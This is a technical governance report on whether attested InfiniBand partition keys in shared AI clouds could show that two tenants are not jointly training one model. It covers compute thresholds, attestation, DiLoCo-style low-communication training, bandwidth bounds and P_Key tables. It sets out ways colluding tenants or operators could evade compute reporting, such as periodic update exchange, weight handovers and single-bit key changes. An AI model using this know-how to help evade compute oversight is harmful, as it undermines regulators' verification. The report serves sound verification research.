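# Can network partitions in shared AI clouds prove that tenants are not training one model together?

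## How do customers share one AI cloud, and who would want proof that they are separate?

An AI cloud rents out machines for training and running AI models. The operator is the company that runs the machines and configures their networks, and a tenant is a customer who rents some of the machines while other customers rent the rest. Tenants mostly pay for time on accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI. Two tenants of one operator may well have accelerators in the same hall, wired to the same switches. Their accelerators are then physically connected, so the operator keeps them apart by configuring the network.

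Tenants normally want this separation because it keeps other tenants away from their data. A regulator or a foreign government might want proof of it because two tenants who pool their accelerators can train a bigger model than either has declared.

### The server and its networks

A common GPU server holds eight GPUs, one or two ordinary processors and several network cards. Some units are larger, such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack. Oracle, which rents out clusters of GB200 machines, sorts the networks around them into three categories.

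The front-end network connects to storage, the operator's other services and, where the tenant needs it, the internet. The back-end network carries training traffic between servers. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one server's network card places data directly into another server's memory, including GPU memory, with very little work for the processors at either end. Oracle built its first large clusters on an Ethernet version of RDMA and added InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, for the GB200. An InfiniBand switch delays a packet by about 500 nanoseconds. The accelerator interconnect is faster than the back-end network but has a shorter reach. It lets one GPU read and write another GPU's memory directly, within a server or across a few servers. NVIDIA's version is NVLink, and the GPUs it connects form an NVLink domain.

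Operators also run a management network, which Oracle's list leaves out, to reach servers that have crashed or have no operating system yet. It connects to a small separate computer on each server's main board, the baseboard management controller, which can switch the server on and off and reload its firmware (the built-in software of its parts). Oracle does mention a separate control path on its Ethernet clusters, where the system that admits a server to the back-end network runs outside that network. InfiniBand's subnet manager, the software that discovers the network and programs the switches and cards, instead runs on the same network that the tenants use.

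### Why joint training needs a connection

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step, an accelerator uses a batch of data to compute the gradient, a list of how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. When many accelerators train one model, each one commonly gets a full copy of the weights and a different batch. They then average their gradients and all apply the same change.

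If the accelerators skip the averaging, their copies of the model diverge, and after a thousand steps each accelerator has a different model. Groups of accelerators can also run many steps separately and then average their weights, which requires less network traffic but still some. If the model is too large for one accelerator, engineers split it across several, and each passes its output to the next at every step.

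Whichever arrangement the engineers choose, numbers have to travel from one group's chips to the other's. The whole idea of using network separation as evidence rests on this. If no data could pass between two tenants' accelerators while they worked, the tenants did not train one model together. (How much data must pass, and over how slow a link, is a matter of numbers that differ a lot between training methods.)

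### Partitions and bare-metal rental

A partition is a set of network ports that may exchange traffic only with each other. At Oracle, each compute cluster that a tenant launches gets its own partition. When the tenant rents another server, Oracle's software adds that server's network cards to the partition, and it removes them when the tenant gives the server back. The cards and switches enforce the partition by checking a label in each packet. A partition is therefore a setting that the operator can change without moving cables, and does change whenever a customer comes or goes.

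The kind of rental determines what the tenant can do inside the server. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for operators, describes two kinds. With a virtual machine, the tenant's operating system runs on top of a hypervisor, which is operator software that divides up the physical server and controls what each customer can reach. With a bare-metal rental, there is no operator hypervisor, and the tenant gets the entire server with root access, which lets it run any software and change nearly any setting.

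NVIDIA rates bare metal as the best isolation from the tenant's point of view, because no neighbour shares the machine and the operator has much less access to it. It also costs the most, partly because the operator has to wipe the memory, erase the local drives and restore all firmware to a known good state between customers. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to suit most computing needs.

Oracle rents its InfiniBand clusters as bare metal, so a tenant with root access can falsify anything the server's operating system reports. A log from that server showing no contact with neighbouring tenants is therefore very weak evidence to an outsider. The tenant cannot install its own firmware on Oracle's network cards, because they accept only firmware with a valid signature, and only the operator controls the switches. Any evidence of separation that a dishonest tenant could not fake has to come from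 the network cards or the switches.

Oracle built its controls to stop a tenant from breaking into somebody else's partition. A regulator must also consider tenants who may both want the connection and won't complain about it. If the operator is willing to help, these tenants don't need to break in. The operator can put both tenants' cards in the same partition with the software it uses for every ordinary customer.

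### How a machine proves its state

Attestation is the general technique for getting a believable report out of a machine that somebody else controls. The work starts before anyone asks a question. In the measured boot that NVIDIA recommends, the server computes a hash of each piece of software as it starts up. A hash is a short number that comes out completely different if even one bit of the software changes. The server hands each hash to a protected chip, the Trusted Platform Module, and the chip folds it into a value that it already holds:

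new value = H(old value ‖ hash)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two numbers end to end. Software can add to this value but can't set it, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the record of what ran before it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

When a distant party wants to know the machine's state, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
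2. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements, using a private key that stays inside the protected chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. A recording of an old report, from a day when the machine was in order, fails at this point.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates. A higher key vouches for the device's key, another key vouches for that one, and the chain ends at a root key that the manufacturer publishes. This is how the verifier knows that a genuine device made the signature and not a program that imitates one.
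5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA calls golden values. These are the hashes that approved software should produce.

Attestation involves four roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself, and the verifier checks its report. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's key and so for the hardware behind it. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance a regulator who closes an inquiry because the verifier found nothing wrong. One organisation can fill more than one role.

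In NVIDIA's account, the attestation service is part of the cloud's own control software, so the operator is checking its own machines. That is sensible if the worry is a hacker or a corrupted server. A regulator would need someone else to be the verifier, because the operator configured the network and is therefore one of the parties being examined.

The report also doesn't show which partitions a server's network cards are in. Boot measurements cover the software a device loaded, but the subnet manager sets a card's partition entries later, whenever a customer's rental starts or ends. So a server could pass every check in NVIDIA's procedure no matter which partitions its cards were in.

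### Who would ask for the proof

A regulator who enforces a limit on the size of training runs is the most obvious party to want this proof. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. If two tenants each declare a run of 6 × 10^24 operations, both runs fall below that threshold. But if the tenants were actually training one model together, the combined run used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceeds it.

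The regulator would currently have to trust what the tenants report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect one training run spread across a reporting boundary.

As a remedy, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the cloud operator the regulator's intermediary. Operators would keep records of who used how much computing power, verify certain facts about their customers' work and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Operators already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. Ansari lists chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw, network bandwidth and the way the GPUs are networked. If the regulator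 trusts the operator, attestation adds little, because the operator can show the regulator its records and partition settings.

That trust may be hard to establish. Heim and colleagues point out that some AI firms run their own data centers and others have exclusive partnerships with the big cloud companies. An operator with a stake in a tenant's model is not a reliable source on what that tenant did. Identity checks on customers help somewhat, since they can expose one company hiding behind two accounts. They do less against two real companies working together, because each would pass the check under its own name.

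Rival states trust each other even less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI until someone can show that it is safe. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each would have to be satisfied that the other was complying. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. *Article VII* of an earlier draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, would also have allowed the inspecting agency to limit the bandwidth and latency between chips, so that the chips could run existing models but not train forbidden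 ones. That provision comes close to using the network as a safeguard, but it would restrict the connections, whereas an attested partition would only provide evidence about them.

An honest tenant might want the proof too. If the law treats everything on one network as a single unit, a small customer could come under suspicion because of what another tenant does, and evidence of separation would be its natural defence.

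### What counts as one cluster

Some rules apply to hardware rather than training runs, so they have to define where one cluster ends and the next begins. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first US attempt. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). NVIDIA's H100, a standard yardstick, performs 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 101,000 H100s.

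"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if they have no direct link. The definition doesn't specify whether a link is a cable or a permission to send. The machines on a shared network with two partitions form one cluster if links are cables, but two if they are permissions.

A hall might have 120,000 H100s on one InfiniBand network, with half in tenant A's partition and half in tenant B's. If a cluster is defined by its cabling, the hall is one cluster with a capacity of about 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, and someone has to report it. If a cluster is defined by which machines are allowed to communicate, the hall is two clusters of about 0.59 × 10^20 each, and nobody has to report either. Each tenant could still perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in about 20 days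 at theoretical peak speed. Pooling the hall would cut that to about 10 days.

Reading "connected" as "permitted to exchange packets" doesn't settle the matter either. On Oracle's InfiniBand network, every network card, whoever rents the server, can exchange packets with the subnet manager, which needs this access to do its job. A strict reader could say that A reaches the manager and the manager reaches B, so A and B are transitively connected. That reading would make bad policy, since the manager does not forward training traffic and Oracle limits the rate of management messages that reach it. The definition allows it because it has no test of how fast data can travel along the whole path from A to B. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining cluster specifications for model training among the field's unsolved problems, and this gap is a good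 example of why.

The same definition appeared in another part of the order, under which the Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model qualified only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the cluster that trained it met the size and networking test. If two foreign tenants jointly trained such a model in two partitions, each below 10^20 operations per second, a cloud company that counted by permissions could conclude that neither partition met the test and that it had nothing to report.

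The order is no longer in force. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 by Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. (Ansari names Executive Order 14179, from the same month, as the revoking order.)

Before that, in September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a permanent reporting rule. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), owners of qualifying clusters would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would keep filing until it had affirmed seven times in a row that nothing had changed. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the thresholds for a cluster as the same 10^20 operations per second and networking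 of 300 Gbit/s or faster. Because this networking threshold is higher than the executive order's, two halls joined only by 200 Gbit/s links would be one cluster under the order and two under the proposal. The bureau drew up the rule to carry out the executive order, which was revoked four months after the proposal.

MIRI's treaty draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The US threshold for computing capacity is over 6,000 times higher. Chips count as networked if they are physically co-located, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three eight-GPU servers in the same building are therefore a covered cluster even with no cable between them, so partitions within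 a shared hall make no difference to what the treaty covers. Partitions between two sites might, but the same ambiguity arises there, because the draft does not specify whether bandwidth means what the cables can carry or what the configuration allows.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s as a compromise. They wanted a speed below that of AI hardware but above almost any internet connection outside a data center, so that no ordinary person would break the treaty by accident. The original definition had no memory limit, which MIRI came to see as a loophole. An evader could spread thousands of GPUs over many small sites, each below 16 H100s, and train over the internet. The draft now includes a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which MIRI estimates would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five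 times as many sites. Those estimates are best treated as rough, because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

The treaty already forbade the scattered network, because its chips would be working together. But MIRI concedes that inspectors who found one site would still have to show that it belonged to the network, and the owner could deny it. In a shared cloud, two tenants in the same hall can also deny that their chips are working together.

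Under the treaty, tenants' denial that they are training a model together could matter a lot. The hall counts as one cluster, and inspectors monitor it however it is partitioned. But the ban applies to training runs, so inspectors still have to decide how many runs are taking place. Two tenants may each carry out an approved run of 6 × 10^23 operations. If they are exchanging gradients, however, they are carrying out a single run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which the treaty prohibits.

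## What exactly would have to be proved?

Switches and network cards forward packets without knowing what the packets are for, so they can't show directly that two tenants "did not train a model together". At most they could show how fast data was able to move between the tenants' machines. A verifier therefore needs a claim about data rates that, if true, rules out joint training or makes it hopelessly slow. It could read as follows:

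*From time t₀ to time t₁, the cross-tenant capacity between machine set A and machine set B never exceeded R bits per second in either direction.*

Cross-tenant capacity is the total rate at which the two tenants' machines could exchange data over all paths, including paths through other machines.

### Capacity, period and machines

Engineers work out such a total by looking for the network's narrowest point. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) gives the usual formula for a whole cluster: cut the network in two, add up the bandwidth of the links that cross the cut, and find the cut with the smallest sum. For two tenants, every cut has to leave A's machines on one side and B's on the other:

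C(A, B) = minimum, over all such cuts, of the summed bandwidth of the links that cross

All data from A to B must cross each of these cuts, so the smallest sum limits the total. If A reaches a shared storage system at 400 Gbit/s, B reaches it at 10 Gbit/s, and there is no other route, the capacity is 10 Gbit/s.

A working partition removes the back-end network from this calculation, because A and B can't exchange packets there. The storage system and the internet remain, and both tenants probably need them. So even a perfectly attested partition only shows that the back-end network contributes zero, and the achievable R depends on all the other routes.

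The test measures capacity rather than actual traffic because capacity depends on cables and settings, which a device might be able to attest. To bound traffic, somebody would have to count the bytes on every path, and the verifier would have to trust the count. The drawback is that two innocent tenants with fast internet connections would fail the test without having exchanged anything.

The claim includes the word "never" because even a brief connection can be long enough to transfer a large model. A model with 100 billion parameters (the individual weights), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 GB, which one 400 Gbit/s port can move in four seconds. A verifier who checks the settings once an hour could easily miss such a connection.

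The machine sets also have to be complete. If tenant A rents another thousand GPUs through a subsidiary and leaves them off the list, the claim can be true of every listed machine and still be useless.

### Four ways to train one model together

In the most common arrangement, every-step exchange, the tenants average their gradients or pass each other the outputs of a split model at every training step.

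In periodic exchange, each tenant trains its own copy for many steps before the two combine their changes. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. As Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it, one round goes like this:

1. Both tenants start from the same weights.
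2. Each runs H ordinary training steps on its own data.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the total change over the round.
4. They average the two changes and treat the average as if it were a gradient. A second optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) applies it to the starting weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Both copy the result and start the next round.

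Tenants can train one model together without having matching data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems these methods create, reports that they still perform well when the participants' datasets follow different distributions. Two tenants could therefore prove to a regulator that they used different data and still have trained the same model.

A handover is simpler. Tenant A trains a model for a while, then gives the saved weights to tenant B, who continues training it. This saves no time, since only one tenant trains at any moment. But the pair can get around a limit on training compute, because each tenant's run can stay below the limit while the total compute used to train the model exceeds it.

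The last possibility is merging, in which the tenants train separate models to the end and then average the weights. The related-work section of *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) distinguishes merging, which combines the models once, from periodic exchange, which combines them repeatedly. The successful merges it cites include models fine-tuned from a common pre-trained model, which two tenants could download from the internet. Models without a shared history are harder to merge, because averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad one. Merging is therefore a doubtful substitute for one large run from scratch, though it may be a good way to pool two fine-tuning efforts.

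A capacity bound can easily exclude every-step exchange, but it can exclude periodic exchange only if R is very low. It can't realistically exclude handovers or merging, because they need only one file to cross once. At 80 Mbit/s, a 200 GB file takes under six hours. To stop it from crossing during a 30-day rental, R would have to be below about 0.6 Mbit/s, and the tenants could still pass the file on before or after the rental.

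A clean handover in the middle of a run requires transferring more data, because the optimizer keeps its own running averages. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, puts the total at about three times the model's parameters. That increases the transfer time from six hours to roughly 17, which would not prevent the handover. A regulator who wants to count every operation that went into a model will need other evidence about where its starting weights came from.

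### How much data has to cross

For every-step and periodic exchange, the average rate in each direction is

r = N × b / (H × s)

where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits sent per parameter, H the number of steps between exchanges and s the length of a step in seconds.

Suppose two tenants train a 100-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients and 10-second steps. If they exchange gradients at every step, each sends 200 GB every 10 seconds, or 160 Gbit/s each way. If they exchange 4-bit updates every 500 steps, each sends 50 GB every 5,000 seconds, or 80 Mbit/s, which is 2,000 times less. The longer interval accounts for a factor of 500 and the lower precision for a factor of four.

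The revoked US executive order set the threshold between one cluster and two at 100 Gbit/s. Every-step exchange in this example is only 1.6 times that threshold, and 8-bit gradients would bring it down to 80 Gbit/s. Periodic exchange is 1,250 times below the threshold. The order was defining clusters, not testing for joint training, and a verifier who used that threshold for R would miss periodic exchange completely.

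The number of accelerators doesn't appear in the formula. If both tenants double their hardware and process twice as much data per step, the traffic between them stays the same. An R low enough for two small tenants is therefore also low enough for two large ones, provided the model size and the step time don't change.

The model's design matters more. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small fraction of its 671 billion parameters for any one piece of text, but the two halves of a joint run would still have to exchange updates for all of them. Douillard and colleagues estimate from the developers' publications that a training step takes 20.1 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 26.9 seconds for Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters. With 4-bit updates every 500 steps, the formula gives about 270 Mbit/s for DeepSeek-V3 and 120 Mbit/s for Llama. Larger models don't need a much higher rate, because their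 steps also take longer.

### Are the example's assumptions realistic?

A simulation by Douillard and colleagues supports the every-step figure. Their simulated model had 100 billion parameters and took 4.9 seconds per step, about half as long as the example's. At that speed, the formula gives 327 Gbit/s. In the simulation, ordinary training needed 184 Gbit/s to keep the accelerators computing half the time and 471 Gbit/s to keep them computing 99% of the time.

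The periodic figure needs more care. Four-bit updates seem to be safe. Douillard and colleagues saw no drop in quality from them, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team measured only a 0.09% rise in loss (the model's average prediction error) on a 2-billion-parameter model. The 500-step interval is less well supported. Douillard and colleagues used intervals of 30 and 100 steps in their scaling experiments, and they warn that the copies drift apart if the interval is too long. With one billion parameters and two copies, the loss rose slightly, from 2.48 at 30 steps to 2.50 at 100.

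The rate of 80 Mbit/s assumes that the tenants send data continuously while they train. In the original DiLoCo, the accelerators wait while the whole update crosses, so on an 80 Mbit/s link they would be idle half the time. Douillard and colleagues solved this by splitting the model into pieces and sending one at a time while training continues. Each piece then arrives a few steps late, but they found the damage negligible for delays of up to 10 steps. Their 100-billion-parameter design has 36 pieces of about 1.4 GB each at 4 bits. Delivering one piece within 10 steps of 10 seconds each takes about 110 Mbit/s, so the tenants would want a slightly faster link than the 80 Mbit/s average suggests.

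A different method reaches the same low rate without the long interval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model in which participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. The software divides each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits for its position in the block. That comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or roughly 2 GB for the whole model. Each participant keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update, so small changes eventually get through. With these settings, the 100-billion-parameter example needs about 73 Mbit/s.

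This compression scheme shows why a published minimum shouldn't be treated as a physical limit. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that loss rose by 32% when it simply rounded every value to 2 bits, and by 83% at 1 bit. Someone who had read only that result might have set R by assuming that tenants need at least 4 bits per parameter, but Lidin and colleagues use about one eighteenth of that. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) claims to cut communication by up to 3,000 times compared with exchanging data at every step, which would bring the example down to 53 Mbit/s.

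Exchanging updates at every step doesn't always require a fast network. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison, was trained over the internet with a method that compresses updates heavily enough to send them at each step. The checkpoint they tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. So this method is worth watching but is not yet as serious a threat as DiLoCo.

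### What low-communication training has achieved

The Covenant run is the largest of these experiments. Its participants each had at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an ordinary internet connection, and the model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slow links. It does show that the run produced a working model of respectable quality for its size.

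The participants in that run needed no direct connection to each other. Each uploaded its updates to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded them. Two tenants in the same hall could do the same from separate, perfectly enforced partitions.

Google's experiment gives more evidence about distance. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of accelerators in four regions of the United States. The team doesn't give the link speed, but says it reserved no more than the minimum bandwidth. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data center, while training that exchanged data at every step over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team compared quality using smaller models. At 9 billion parameters, the DiLoCo version averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 67.8 and 56.2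 for ordinary training.

Charles and colleagues made the cleanest measurements, tuning DiLoCo and ordinary training separately at each model size up to 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 0.7% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters and 0.1% lower at 2.4 billion. With eight copies, it was still 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Two colluding tenants need only two copies, which is the most favourable case.

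Part of DiLoCo's advantage, though, comes from its second optimizer, which helps even without a slow network. At 2.4 billion parameters, a single copy trained with that optimizer also beat ordinary training, by 0.4%. Splitting the work between two sites did about 0.3% worse than that single copy.

Other results are less favorable. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a loss of 2.7233 for exchange at every step and 2.8020 for DiLoCo, which is nearly 3% higher. Its own method lowers DiLoCo's loss only to 2.7842. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) argues that most studies compare loss and neglect how the models do on practical tasks after fine-tuning. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, that study also found its version of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training. After fine-tuning, the team's own 5-billion-parameter models did better at school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but worse on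 a hard knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4).

The table applies each group's settings to the 100-billion-parameter example.

| Settings | Bits per parameter | Steps between exchanges | Rate each way in the example | Largest real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every-step exchange | 16 | 1 | 160 Gbit/s | standard practice |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 16 | 24 | 6.7 Gbit/s | 12 billion parameters, four US regions |
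| Douillard and colleagues | 4 | 100 | 400 Mbit/s | 4 billion parameters, two copies |
| The worked example | 4 | 500 | 80 Mbit/s | – |
| Lidin and colleagues | 0.22 | 30 | 73 Mbit/s | 72 billion parameters, over the internet |

None of these groups has trained a frontier model this way. The Covenant run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is about one-twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The careful comparisons with ordinary training stop at around 10 billion parameters. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated failures among millions of chips but used on the order of a thousand physical chips. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a framework for models above 100 billion parameters and claims to speed up distributed training 357 times, but this is still far from the frontier.

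A verifier should probably take little comfort from that gap. In the measurements by Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo did better relative to ordinary training as models grew, and two tenants who want to get around a legal limit may accept a model that is 1% or even 3% worse. A company may also have better methods than it has published. It would be prudent to assume that periodic exchange works at frontier scale until someone shows that it doesn't.

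### How low R would have to be

Governance researchers have already proposed bandwidth limits of this kind, but as restrictions on hardware rather than as something to prove about a shared cloud. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed groups of chips with fast links within each group and severely limited links outside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes network equipment with a physical switch that would allow either about 1 Mbit/s or about 400 Gbit/s, with the aim of making large training runs take around 100 times longer.

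A limit of 1 Mbit/s comes close to that aim even against low-communication methods. The 50 GB update in the example would take 4.6 days to cross after 83 minutes of training, so two tenants who waited for each update would train 80 times more slowly. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, they would train about 73 times more slowly. The tenants could exchange updates less often, but nobody has published how well a large model trains with thousands of steps between exchanges. At the extreme, they would merge their models once, at the end of training.

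*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) questions bandwidth caps because low-communication training undermines them. It also warns that evasion may be hard to detect unless auditors can link compute use across disconnected clusters. The arithmetic supports the objection to caps measured in gigabits per second. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would still hinder joint training, but cloud customers can hardly work with it, because they need to load datasets and save copies of their models, and most will want internet access. An R of 1 Mbit/s is therefore feasible only if it applies just to data passing between A and B, which requires knowing which of the bytes that A sends to a storage system reach B.

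### Who may be lying

Cloud operators already promise their customers isolation, but only from other tenants who try to access their data without permission. The promise doesn't cover data that a tenant chooses to send, since a customer who uploads a file to the internet hasn't suffered a breach. It also doesn't specify a value for R. How much these gaps matter depends on who is dishonest.

If only the tenants are dishonest, the operator's settings and records are reliable, and the partition does separate the two sets of machines on the back-end network. But the tenants can still exchange updates through the operator's legitimate services, as the Covenant participants did. An honest operator could easily overlook a flow of 80 Mbit/s among its customers' normal internet traffic.

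Monitoring what the accelerators are doing wouldn't help much either. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network use, in tests where nobody was trying to fool them. From these, the operator would learn only that both tenants are training models, which both have openly declared. Heim and colleagues note that operators can't currently verify more detailed properties of a customer's work without access to its code and data. So even if the operator is honest, the verifier needs a promise that operators don't ordinarily make, covering the total data rate between two named customers over every route.

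If the operator is colluding with the tenants, its promise that they are isolated is not independent evidence. The operator can show the verifier correct settings and change them a minute later, or leave some machines off the list. The evidence has to come from devices that sign their own reports with keys the operator doesn't have, and even then the operator controls the building and the cables.

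In the hardest case, the hardware maker is also under suspicion. Every attestation report depends on the maker's root key, so a dishonest maker could certify a network card whose firmware reports one partition table and enforces another, and the report would pass every check. This is a natural worry under a treaty between the United States and China, because NVIDIA is an American company and Chinese inspectors would have to rely on its signature, though it may sound far-fetched for a domestic regulator. Ansari argues that such verification should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. If the maker is a suspect, inspectors would need some evidence that doesn't depend on its chips. The physical bandwidth switch in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is designed with this in mind, since inspectors could check it with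 cameras and visits without relying on the chips.

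## How do InfiniBand partition keys separate tenants?

On a shared InfiniBand network, packets from different tenants cross the same switches, and each packet carries a number, the partition key (P_Key), that keeps them apart. Each server's network card holds a table of the keys it may use, and the switch port it plugs into usually holds a matching table. The hardware drops any packet whose key the tables don't allow. To show that the back-end network adds nothing to cross-tenant capacity, an operator would have to prove that these tables are correct on every port and stay correct for the whole rental.

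### The key, bit by bit

A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 name the partition, and the top bit records the port's membership: 1 for a full member, 0 for a limited member. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, a guide for operators, gives the matching rule. Two keys p and q match if

(p AND 0x7FFF) = (q AND 0x7FFF), and at least one of p and q is 0x8000 or higher

The first condition compares the lower 15 bits, and the second requires at least one full member. The key 0x8101 (0x marks a hexadecimal number) means full membership of partition 0x0101, and the key 0x0101 means limited membership of the same partition.

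Two limited members of a partition can't communicate with each other, but both can communicate with a full member. An operator can therefore offer a shared service, such as storage, by making the server a full member and its customers limited members. Every customer can then reach the server but not the other customers.

A partition number has 15 bits, which allow 32,768 values. Zero is invalid, and 0x7FFF is the default partition, which every port belongs to so that the subnet manager can reach it. That leaves 32,766 for tenants. RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)*, a guide for programmers, explains that a port can be in several partitions at once. It can be a full member of some and a limited member of others.

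### A packet's journey

Suppose a program on server A1 sends data to server A2.

1. The program opens a connection and chooses a row in its port's P_Key table. It can't type in a key of its own, so it can only use partitions that the port already belongs to.
2. A1's card copies the key from that row into the packet's header.
3. The first switch compares the key with its own table for A1's port and drops the packet if the key isn't there.
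4. Other switches forward the packet by its destination address, which the subnet manager assigned.
5. The last switch checks the key again before it sends the packet out to A2.
6. A2's card compares the key with the one that its end of the connection uses. If they don't match, the card silently drops the packet, and some cards add one to a counter of bad keys.

The subnet manager takes no part in this. It writes the tables beforehand, and the cards and switches enforce them.

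According to IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, the standard requires network cards to check partition keys but makes the check optional for switches. NVIDIA's guide also treats the switch check as something the operator turns on. Without it, only the network cards enforce the partitions, and those cards sit inside the tenants' own servers. If the two tenants are cooperating, a verifier would much rather rely on the switches.

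Partition keys don't restrict subnet management packets, which the subnet manager uses to configure devices. O'Reilly's *The SMI and Partitions* explains that the interface that handles these packets counts as a member of every partition. A card therefore accepts them whatever key they carry. If two tenants' servers could send each other these packets, they would have a path that P_Keys can't block, so the operator has to block it another way.

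### Four hosts and two tenants

Tenant A rents hosts A1 and A2, and tenant B rents B1 and B2. All four are limited members of the default partition. Each tenant's hosts are also full members of that tenant's own partition.

| Host | Keys in its table |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0x7FFF, 0x8101 |
| A2 | 0x7FFF, 0x8101 |
| B1 | 0x7FFF, 0x8102 |
| B2 | 0x7FFF, 0x8102 |

The four hosts make six pairs.

| Pair | In the default partition | In a tenant partition | Can they talk? |
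|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | no, both limited | yes, both full in 0x0101 | yes |
| B1 and B2 | no, both limited | yes, both full in 0x0102 | yes |
| A1 and B1 | no, both limited | none in common | no |
| A1 and B2 | no, both limited | none in common | no |
| A2 and B1 | no, both limited | none in common | no |
| A2 and B2 | no, both limited | none in common | no |

The subnet manager holds 0xFFFF, which makes it a full member of the default partition, so it can talk to all four.

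Suppose the operator adds 0x8102 to A1's table. (If the switches also check keys, A1's switch port needs the same entry, and the subnet manager writes both.) A1 can immediately communicate with B1 and B2. A2 still can't reach them directly, but A1 could relay its data. If A1's port runs at 400 Gbit/s, it can carry even the 160 Gbit/s that every-step exchange needs in the 100-billion-parameter example. Periodic exchange, at 80 Mbit/s, would use 0.02% of the port's bandwidth.

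An even smaller change, to a single bit in an existing entry, has the same effect. If the operator changes A1's default key from 0x7FFF to 0xFFFF, A1 becomes a full member of a partition that every host belongs to and can talk to all of them.

Neither change alters the tables of B1 and B2, so a verifier who inspected only tenant B's machines would miss both. Confirming that the two tenants have different keys is not enough either, because they still have different keys after the second change. The verifier needs the table of every port, including the membership bits.

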